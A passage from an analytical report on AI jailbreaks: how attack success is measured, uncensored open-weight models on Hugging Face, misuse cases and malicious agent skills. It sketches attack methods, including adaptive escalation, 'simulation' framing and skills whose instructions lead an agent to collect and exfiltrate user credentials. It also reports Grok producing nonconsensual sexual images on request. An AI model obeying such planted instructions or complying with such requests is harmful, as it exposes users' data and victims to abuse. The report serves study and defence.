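Public techniques were also less successful in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. Expert guidance produced none on Grok 4.5, although it had produced ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits this exception when it says that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every area tested.

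The dollar figures are based on the assumption that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. A person with only a list of techniques would have to build the tools or work by hand. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind a more detailed cost estimate, the amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not.

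### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. Suppose someone tests 1,000 combinations at random and none works. By a standard rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all combinations would work. Three in 1,000 of 100 million is 300,000, so many working combinations could remain even after a search as large as FAR.AI's.

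The test also used only fixed prompts, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, whereas a real attacker can read the model's reply and adjust the next message. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run at this scale, though the researchers consider them particularly effective against the best-protected models. Cisco's gradual steering is adaptive, so its success with ChatGPT and Claude doesn't contradict the zeros in the table. Cisco may also have tested older models, since Digital Trends doesn't give the versions.

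The zeros are also weak evidence about safety training itself. Timm and colleagues tested each company's live service, where classifiers and other safeguards may block answers the trained model would have given. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on these safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The underlying models may still have both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described.

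Some experts have nevertheless become more optimistic about these defences. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, as someone who spent a decade working on this kind of security and was until recently fairly pessimistic that anyone could protect effectively against determined misuse.

Attackers can avoid a well-protected model's safeguards by using a less protected model that can do the same task. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models.

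### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads this work, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release, that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The specialists needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. They eventually got past every system they tested.

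These specialists can adapt their attacks, which helps explain why they always succeeded while FAR.AI's fixed combinations failed on two models. They presumably became more skilled over those six months, in which case the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours understates how much harder the safeguards became to defeat. Someone who starts with only a public prompt might take far longer or give up.

The gap between biology and other areas probably reflects what developers chose to protect against. Timm and colleagues note that developers have put the most effort into preventing biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they expect safeguards to be weaker elsewhere. Misinformation is one such area. In 2025, according to The Indian Express, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 on attacks against six models. Their misinformation prompts always worked on models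 from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded.

### Results on newer models

Other comparisons partly match FAR.AI's ranking. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own security index, though F5 sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. An earlier benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 systems without naming them. No system did better under attempted jailbreaks than on ordinary safety questions, and none earned a grade above "Good" for resisting jailbreaks.

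In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a tracker that covers newer models from several developers. The tracker's most detailed security results concern prompt injection. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 64.7%.

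A model that resists prompt injection may still comply when its own user tries to jailbreak it. Google's models did best in this test five months after FAR.AI had found 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have improved its safeguards against jailbreaks in between, but a test of resistance to instructions hidden in a web page can't show whether it did.

Gray Swan tests chemical and biological misuse separately, and in those tests it found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. This fits the success of gradual escalation and the UK institute's experience. News reports of the launch give no misuse percentages for individual models, so they don't show whether the newest Claude and GPT models would still resist the kinds of combination that FAR.AI tried in July.

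### How researchers score a jailbreak

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. Shen and colleagues counted any answer that didn't decline or evade the question. Wei and colleagues required the answer to be on topic but didn't judge its quality or accuracy, although they thought many answers looked informative. Both rules count a confident but completely wrong answer as a success.

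A jailbreak's reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, ten tries have an 89% chance of at least one success, since the chance of ten failures is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A researcher could accurately report either 20% or 89%. Gray Swan's figures are for up to 15 attacks. If each attack worked 17% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the 15 would succeed about 94% of the time, close to Nemotron's result.

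The choice of requests can also raise or lower a jailbreak's success rate. The models would have answered many of the questions in Shen and colleagues' test without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues checked for this by asking each of their questions ten times without one. In chemistry and explosives, where outside experts had disagreed about how harmful some requests were, the models refused almost all of them.

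FAR.AI used stricter scoring than either of the 2023 studies. A language model graded each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on content, so general background alone would not have counted as a successful attack.

To check the grading software, members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 answers by hand. Its grades matched theirs on 89% of the answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that their test may have understated the number of jailbreaks, but they don't think this affects the comparison between models.

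Scoring errors could affect the comparison between areas. The software missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses were probably not spread evenly, and the same scoring found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good protection than finding none in cybersecurity, where the software missed only 11% of successes.

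This scoring does not establish that any answer is correct, because no specialist in weapons or biology assessed the answers. The team members who labelled them were not specialists, and they checked whether each answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Researchers can't safely check a weapons recipe by following it, but they can make a model refuse questions with known answers, then jailbreak it and mark its answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) did this with mathematics problems and other questions. It defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's usual accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 80% of the problems right and a jailbreak reduces this to 40%, the tax is 50%.

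Many of the jailbreaks greatly reduced the model's ability, by up to 91%, though a few preserved nearly all of it. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much ability the model lost, so a technique could get past nearly every refusal and still produce mostly wrong answers. More capable models did no better. One likely reason for the loss is that some jailbreaks make the task harder. A model that has to decode a request, stay in character and follow rules about wording may do worse on the mathematics.

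A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found instead that the tax disappears as models become more capable, according to Timm and colleagues' summary. The 2025 study included Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now several generations old, so the results may conflict because newer models can handle a complicated prompt and still do the task well. The two studies may also have used different jailbreaks. Either way, poor answers from older models are no longer a good reason to expect poor answers from current ones.

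Chatbots also appear to have given some users accurate information on dangerous subjects. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Biology and terrorism experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. Digital Trends doesn't say how many of these users used a jailbreak.

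A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure how useful the answers are, even if they are accurate. A correct answer may repeat what is already in a textbook or leave out the practical skill that the work requires. If an answer mixes right and wrong steps, a beginner may be unable to tell which are which, while an expert could correct the errors but needs less help to begin with.

### What public collections leave out

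Public jailbreaks are a skewed sample of all jailbreaks. The Indian Express reports that some people still keep new techniques to themselves, as some Discord users did in 2023, and nobody can estimate how many of these there are or how well they work.

Published prompts are the ones developers are most likely to have blocked already, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2023. If a well-known prompt fails on a new model, the developer may have trained the model to recognise that prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. A success is more informative, because it shows that a public technique still works even though the developer could easily have found it.

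Rewriting the techniques let FAR.AI test whether a weakness remained after a developer had blocked the original prompt, but FAR.AI could not include ideas that nobody had published. Researchers also leave some material unpublished, for good reasons. Wei and colleagues left out the prompts for their strongest attacks. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version only to governments, safety institutes, AI developers and established security researchers.

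## Open models with their refusals removed

A downloaded open-weight model doesn't come with the safeguards around the strongest models in FAR.AI's test. Anyone who has the model's parameters can alter them to make an uncensored model, which rarely refuses.

Someone who removes an open model's refusals has to do it only once, and the change works for everyone who downloads that copy. A jailbreak has to be included in every conversation and may stop working when the developer changes the model. The original developer can't repair copies on other people's computers or see what people ask them. Releasing a better-protected version doesn't help much, because the old copies keep working. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the technical protections for open models immature.

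Uncensored models still refuse sometimes. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary ones. The researchers counted any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as an answer, so some answers may have been useless. But two grading models also rated the uncensored models' replies at about 4.2 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with less than 2 for the ordinary models' replies.

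### A census of altered models

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for 55 terms in several languages and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of them as irrelevant, which left 12,360 linked to removing safeguards.

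| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Merges of altered models with other models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

GPT-5 classified each repository once and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The census also left out other hosting sites and private collections.

At least 1,055 accounts published original altered models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Producers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. People used the tool for 54% of the new originals in early 2026. They made roughly 155 a month in other or unstated ways, which is still more than the earlier 89, so the tool may not explain the whole increase.

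Most of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or home graphics card. Producers modify whichever open models are popular. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models. 10a Labs attributes the rise to how widely available Qwen is, and found no sign that producers were choosing models because they were Chinese.

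### Why deleting the original achieves little

People compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so it needs less memory. The 8,164 compressed copies amount to about 2.4 for each of the 3,471 originals. Each copy is a complete model that works without the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original, copies in other formats remain on other accounts, on other sites and on the computers of people who have downloaded them.

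Even if every altered copy were deleted, someone could make another as long as the developer's open model is available. An NPR story from May 2026, published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reports that altering a model this way can take only a few minutes.

The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average would be about 1.9. The average also doesn't show how many originals have no copies. Deleting one of those could remove the only public version, although people presumably copy popular models most.

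Only 24% of the producers also make compressed copies. Other people make most of them, and three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. One of the three runs a public system for requesting particular models, with about 3,000 discussions. 10a Labs therefore thinks that action against a few such accounts would affect availability more than action against producers. Another of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs, its models still exist as further copies elsewhere, but the census gives no count of these.

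People may also save models when they expect a ban. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. Its users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People can copy text models just as easily.

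### Why the counts differ

By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 11,598 uncensored models, nearly as many as the later census. They started with 17,104 likely candidates on Hugging Face and judged each one by its description and the models and datasets it came from. This method was right about 99% of the time on examples that people had labelled.

Lin and colleagues used a broader definition than 10a Labs. It covered any model without proper safeguards, including general models whose developers never added them. It also included R1-1776, which Perplexity had altered to answer politically censored questions. Three quarters of the total were compressed copies. Excluding these copies, Lin and colleagues counted 2,951 models and 10a Labs counted 4,018. Growth probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also used different definitions and covered different years.

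News reports usually count these models by their labels. According to the WXXI News story, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", meaning altered by one particular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that figure covers three labels.

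| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered models, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models with one label | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

The tenfold rise since 2024 is good evidence of rapid growth because both figures are for the same label. Some of the rise may only mean that more uploaders now use the label. Searching by label also misses altered models that have a different name or no description.

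Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the uncensored models (16.52%) as violating its content policy. The flag was the tag "Not For All Audiences", which Hugging Face describes in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* as a way to spare visitors sexual or violent content they didn't ask for. Anyone can propose the tag, but it is added only if the repository's owners accept it. The percentage is therefore the share of models with a content warning, and is a poor measure of how many violations the platform had found.

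### Downloads and users

The models in the 2025 study had an average of 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000. The ten most downloaded accounted for nearly half of all downloads, and none of them had "uncensored" in its name. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral had released without safeguards. Many people who downloaded it probably had no interest in avoiding refusals.

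Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Software that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads for one user, and a hobbyist may try ten versions in an evening and keep none. But a single download can serve many people. One erotic role-play service in the study had over 14,000 active users, according to its Discord page, and ran on a few uncensored models under new names.

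Applications give a better idea of what people do with the models, because building one takes effort. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated alteration tool came out and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that makes open models easy to install, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. Most of the applications are obscure, with an average of about seven stars each.

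### What people want the models for

Apart from general uncensored chat, the uses that uploaders advertise most often involve fiction. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for keywords and found 3,446 that offered adult role-play and 2,369 that offered adult storytelling. Another 807 advertised unrestricted coding, 413 offensive cybersecurity and 390 medical advice or anatomy. Many models appeared in more than one category. People may use the models for something other than what the uploaders advertise.

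Security professionals say they need a model that will imitate an attacker. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Ordinary models often refuse this work, even for honest professionals. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered models online to customers who want to test defences. Some security firms value altered models for this, while others prefer to retrain a model themselves.

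Privacy is a weaker reason to remove refusals, because any open model that runs offline on the user's own computer keeps conversations from the developer, even with its refusals intact. An altered model is more useful to someone whose reasonable requests keep being refused, but it also complies with most requests that should be refused.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created one of the tools for removing refusals, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He believes that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. When asked about criminals, he told NPR that AI models are tools and compared them to search engines.

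### What critics fear

Critics worry most about users who want help with violence or crime. The WXXI News story describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody seems to have verified the claim, and it's unclear whether the answers were accurate or included anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls received a recommendation for an alteration tool.

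Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, is more concerned that altered models will encourage violence than that they will provide information. Some respond enthusiastically to plans for an attack, which he fears could push an isolated person further towards violence. Removing a model's refusals may also remove the only objection that person would have heard.

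There is firmer evidence of commercial misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used uncensored models. Ten of the services offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered adult role-play, which the study treats as malicious although it is often legal. However, the study also cites reports of role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse on one service. The researchers also found 32 relevant listings on three criminal forums. Most promoted an application, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build a cheaper alternative to the malicious chatbots on sale.

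Estimates of how many applications are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless, even though 16% of the applications were for processing documents. In the 2025 study, two people reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. The higher figure could be due to newer applications, a wider search or a stricter classifier.

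The danger of an altered model also depends on how capable the original was. According to the WXXI News story, open models are less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. Security researchers told NPR that this gap may still give companies an advantage, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with open models exploit them. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, sounded less confident in November, when he said open models were becoming almost as good as the leading ones and told Transformer that altered versions were "certainly problematic".

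### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy is clearer about harmful purposes than about models with their refusals removed. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy's ban on content designed to damage or break into systems, and on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The policy also prohibits terrorist content and sexual content that involves minors or was created without consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

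None of these rules bans removing refusals in itself. A model that its maker advertises for cyberattacks seems to break them, but it is less clear whether a general model that would write malware if asked does too. Lin and colleagues treat uploading uncensored models as a violation in itself, which goes further than the rules' wording. A separate clause, apparently for Australian users, comes closer to their view. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, it requires uploaders to minimise the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, so what a model can do matters as well as what its maker intended.

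Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts. For models that users report as high risk, its newsletter lists milder steps, such as making a model less visible or asking its owner to make it private or control who can download it. Much of this depends on people noticing a problem. The company's *Moderation*, a page of user instructions, explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Someone who downloads an uncensored model because they want one has little reason to report it.

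In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others that could help with them. He counted 6,500 models with labels showing that someone had removed their safeguards, which does not necessarily violate the platform's policies. He argues that enforcement has become more pressing since Nvidia agreed to buy the platform.

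Enforcement has been patchy even where the rules are explicit. In June, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen tools from one user for making fake nude images of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations, but many others were still online. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covers a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found that only 3% of the hosted applications it audited checked their output.

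Development of a leading tool for removing refusals ended in November. That may slow the creation of altered versions of future models, but people who already have the software can keep using it, and the models they have made still work.

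## Harms and benefits of open sharing

People who misuse a shared jailbreak or an uncensored model might have done the same thing without it. A technique's added risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do.

A simple estimate of the harm from sharing a technique multiplies the number of people who attempt something harmful, the increase in their chance of success, and the severity of each success. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a scam that works 20% of the time, and a shared technique raises this to 22%. Successful scams rise from 200 to 220. If each one costs a victim $500, the added harm is $10,000. If the scammers already had an equally good substitute, such as another model that gives the same help without a jailbreak, the technique adds no harm.

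Sharing can also draw in people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If an easy technique attracts another 100 scammers, about 22 of them will succeed, which is more than the 20 extra successes among the original 1,000. The added risk therefore falls to zero only if a substitute is as effective as the technique and as easy to find and use.

These numbers are mostly unknown for real techniques. But documented cases often show whether people needed a shared technique, and sometimes what else they could have used.

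### Sexual images of real people

In the largest documented case, which began in late December 2025, people on the social network X simply asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The article conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

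The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million, but it also counted images of men and children and covered eleven days. The group extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000 images.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images it generated, from the last week of December and New Year's Day. In the examples Bouchaud describes, users didn't need a jailbreak because Grok complied when they asked plainly for what they wanted.

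Tools for making fake nudes already existed, yet the number of images rose enormously. Grok was free, it was part of a platform people already used, and it posted the results publicly, so anyone could see which requests worked and repeat them. The number fell sharply after X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January. The older tools were evidently a poor substitute for most of these users, even if they could produce more explicit pictures.

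Shared workarounds matter more when a model refuses a request. In mid-January, X said that it would no longer let users get images of real people in revealing clothing from Grok's public account. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it sometimes still made such images after they told it the person did not consent. According to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused similar requests from Reuters. Someone would have needed a workaround to get the images from those models, but could also have switched to Grok.

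Some people trade such workarounds anyway. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, who has followed a Telegram group for a couple of years as its members look for ways past image generators' safeguards, mostly to harass and abuse women. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* also describes Telegram users exchanging tips. These groups show demand for the techniques, but nobody has counted the images that members could not have made without the shared techniques.

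In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described a jailbreak that the security company Mindgard had found on ChatGPT and then used on Grok to make nude and violent images. Mindgard's founder said that someone could adapt it to make fakes of a real person, but the article gives no example of this. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, though Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually work.

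Forums for fake nudes rely much more on open models than on jailbreaks. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. Stable Diffusion models made about 42% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan, an open video model, made 66.5% of the videos. The researchers saw only a few cases of people jailbreaking general services.

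Sharing clearly helped these users. The threads and the guides they linked to led to 1,451 models made for explicit content, 864 of them trained to depict a particular person, nearly always a famous woman. Almost all the explicit models were on one archive site. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted nearly everything there, and 63% of the models had disappeared from the original site at least once but were still available for download.

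Removing models of celebrities would do less to help people who aren't famous. They appeared in 56% of the images and videos, and current tools can work from a single photograph of them. Earlier studies put their share at less than 5%, but this comparison may exaggerate the increase because a major forum in those studies allowed only celebrities as targets. Cui and colleagues' software for recognising celebrities was also wrong on 12% of a test sample.

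Most people who requested images seem to have lacked the skill to make them themselves. A small group made much of the content, and its most active member produced 780 items. If these producers stopped, requesters would have to learn the methods or find a paid service. Action against a few accounts might therefore prevent more harm than blocking a prompt.

### Cybercrime and extremist material

Serious misuse of a model doesn't always involve a shared technique. The Indian Express reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Liu and colleagues report that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work without human direction. The newspaper does not trace the campaign to a jailbreak from a public forum, and a state-backed team could have developed its own. The AI may have greatly increased what the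 hackers could do even if public sharing contributed little or nothing.

Less skilled criminals have more to gain from a ready-made jailbreak because they are less able to invent one. But some already use uncensored models, and others could probably guess that a model might help them if they claimed to be testing a network's defences. A new jailbreak adds risk only if it works better than these alternatives or reaches people who don't know about them.

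Extremists have sometimes needed no technique either. Bouchaud found Nazi and ISIS propaganda among Grok's images, some of it made in response to undisguised requests. However, the Indian Express reports that about three years earlier, counterterrorism researchers were already watching far-right extremists discuss how to make AI content that was offensive but legal and would get past moderators.

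The newspaper also describes an experiment at the University of Technology Sydney, where researchers presented a request as a "simulation" and a commercial model produced a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with images and posts for different platforms. The experiment did not test whether the campaign would persuade anyone. Propagandists can already write posts and edit pictures by hand, so a jailbreak mainly saves them labour. The added risk is that they can make more attempts, though each post may be no more persuasive than before.

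### Insecure and malicious skills

Copying a technique can also harm the person who copies it. Someone who pastes a jailbreak into a chat window risks a wrong answer or a suspended account. Installing an agent skill can be much more dangerous because the agent may run the skill's scripts with access to files and passwords. In December 2025, security researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware. Liu and colleagues explain that once a user approves a skill, it can read files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

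A malicious skill is one written to cause harm. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that appears to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to gather diagnostic files, its settings add the user's cloud credentials, and its script sends everything to an outside server. Each step might look reasonable alone, so a person who reads only the instructions could miss the theft.

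A vulnerable skill has a weakness that can lead to harm even if its author meant well. For example, it may install the newest version of another program, so an attacker who tampers with that program can reach everyone who uses the skill. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts a skill as malicious only after confirming harmful behaviour, and excludes careless mistakes.

Researchers have measured both problems in different ways. Liu and colleagues scanned for risky patterns in general, while Wang and colleagues looked for malicious skills and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another large search for skills with confirmed malicious behaviour. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues took skills that scanners had flagged and checked whether the surrounding software project explained the suspicious behaviour.

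| Source | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1% had at least one "vulnerability" |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 skills | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills | 620 flagged, 400 confirmed malicious (0.27%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of a skill and its project | 15 still suspicious (0.52%) |

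The first result is so much higher because Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely risky, which their scanner can't reliably tell apart. The scanner flagged skills for security testing most often (67.4%), although many of these were legitimate tools working as intended. On 200 skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real problems. The false alarms and missed problems nearly cancel out, so 26% may be about right for this broad definition of "vulnerability".

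That figure is a poor estimate of how many skill authors mean harm. Even the patterns that Liu and colleagues say strongly suggest malicious intent appeared in 5.2% of skills, about 20 times the rate of malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed. Some of the difference may be because the later search missed malicious skills. Liu and colleagues also left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, and malicious skills are especially likely to disappear.

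Wang and colleagues' software flagged 620 skills. They confirmed that 400 were malicious and were waiting for the registries to respond, but several people, including Zhang and colleagues, have cited 620 as the number of malicious skills. If 0.27% of skills were malicious and someone installed 20 at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 5%. People don't choose skills at random, though, and nobody seems to know how often users installed the 400.

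The registries' own scanners give much more alarming results, flagging 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. A skill that reads passwords may look dangerous until a reviewer sees that it belongs to a password manager, so the researchers compared flagged skills with their projects. The 0.52% that remained suspicious is a share of the flagged pairs they examined, not of all skills.

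Their check of a skill's GitHub project could also wrongly clear some malicious skills, since a careful attacker can build a convincing project around one. It works only for skills that have a GitHub project, but ClawHub, which has had some of the worst attacks, hosts skills itself. *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco report that a single campaign planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry.

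In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *Technical Report* (2026) reports that attackers often upload skills in bulk and republish the same skill under new names. The danger therefore depends heavily on the registry and the date, and an average across all registries can hide these differences.

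A skill's popularity is little assurance that it is safe. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that over 90% of popular skills failed its audit, although its system blocks any skill that fails even one initial check. A harmless skill can also become dangerous later. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations. Sharing a skill can also harm the person who wrote it. The same researchers found 12 working passwords and access keys that people had published inside their skills.

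### Benefits of sharing

The benefits of sharing should be judged the same way as the harms, by counting only what people could not have had without it.

One claimed benefit of open sharing is that developers learn about flaws and fix them. Wang and colleagues reported all 400 confirmed skills to the registries, which can remove them or warn users. But reporting a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix. The loophole that LayerX reported to Anthropic was still open weeks later, and Grok's developer, called SpaceXAI by July, did not respond to Axios. Researchers can also report flaws privately, so publication mainly adds pressure on the developer. X restricted Grok after a public outcry and several government investigations, though the outcry was about the images rather than a published technique.

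Public collections also give defenders material for tests. Published jailbreak techniques made it easier for FAR.AI to build its list of 67. But *MalSkillBench* found that most real examples of malicious skills came from a few large campaigns, so a detector could score well on them by learning to recognise one trick. The researchers added artificial examples to cover other kinds of attack. Holzbauer and colleagues could not find labelled collections that earlier studies had promised to release, so they could not compare results directly.

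The best-supported benefit of open sharing is that outsiders can check developers' claims. X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and only an outsider's attempt to get such images could show how well the new limits worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still online, while xAI maintained that it had deployed new safeguards. Tests can also expose weak claims by critics. Axios could not reproduce Mindgard's jailbreak, which suggests that the jailbreak did not work reliably.

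None of these checks required a newspaper to print a ready-to-use prompt. Axios reviewed Mindgard's prompt and described the results without publishing the prompt itself. Other researchers would need the wording to repeat the test, but Mindgard could give it to them privately.

Shared workarounds probably help the most people by relieving over-refusal, since many ordinary users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get past a refusal. A doctor may ask about a fatal dose to treat an overdose, a novelist may want help with a gory scene, and a security worker may need to see how an attack works to stop it.

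These people also have substitutes. The doctor can check a reference work, and the novelist can write the scene without AI. If a workaround gives the doctor an answer in one minute instead of ten, it saves nine minutes, minus the time it takes to check an answer that may be wrong. The gain could be much larger for a security worker whose tools refuse requests all day. The benefit is plausible and possibly large, but no study seems to have measured the time saved in any of the three professions, so nobody can yet weigh it against the added risk.

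### Whether to publish a technique

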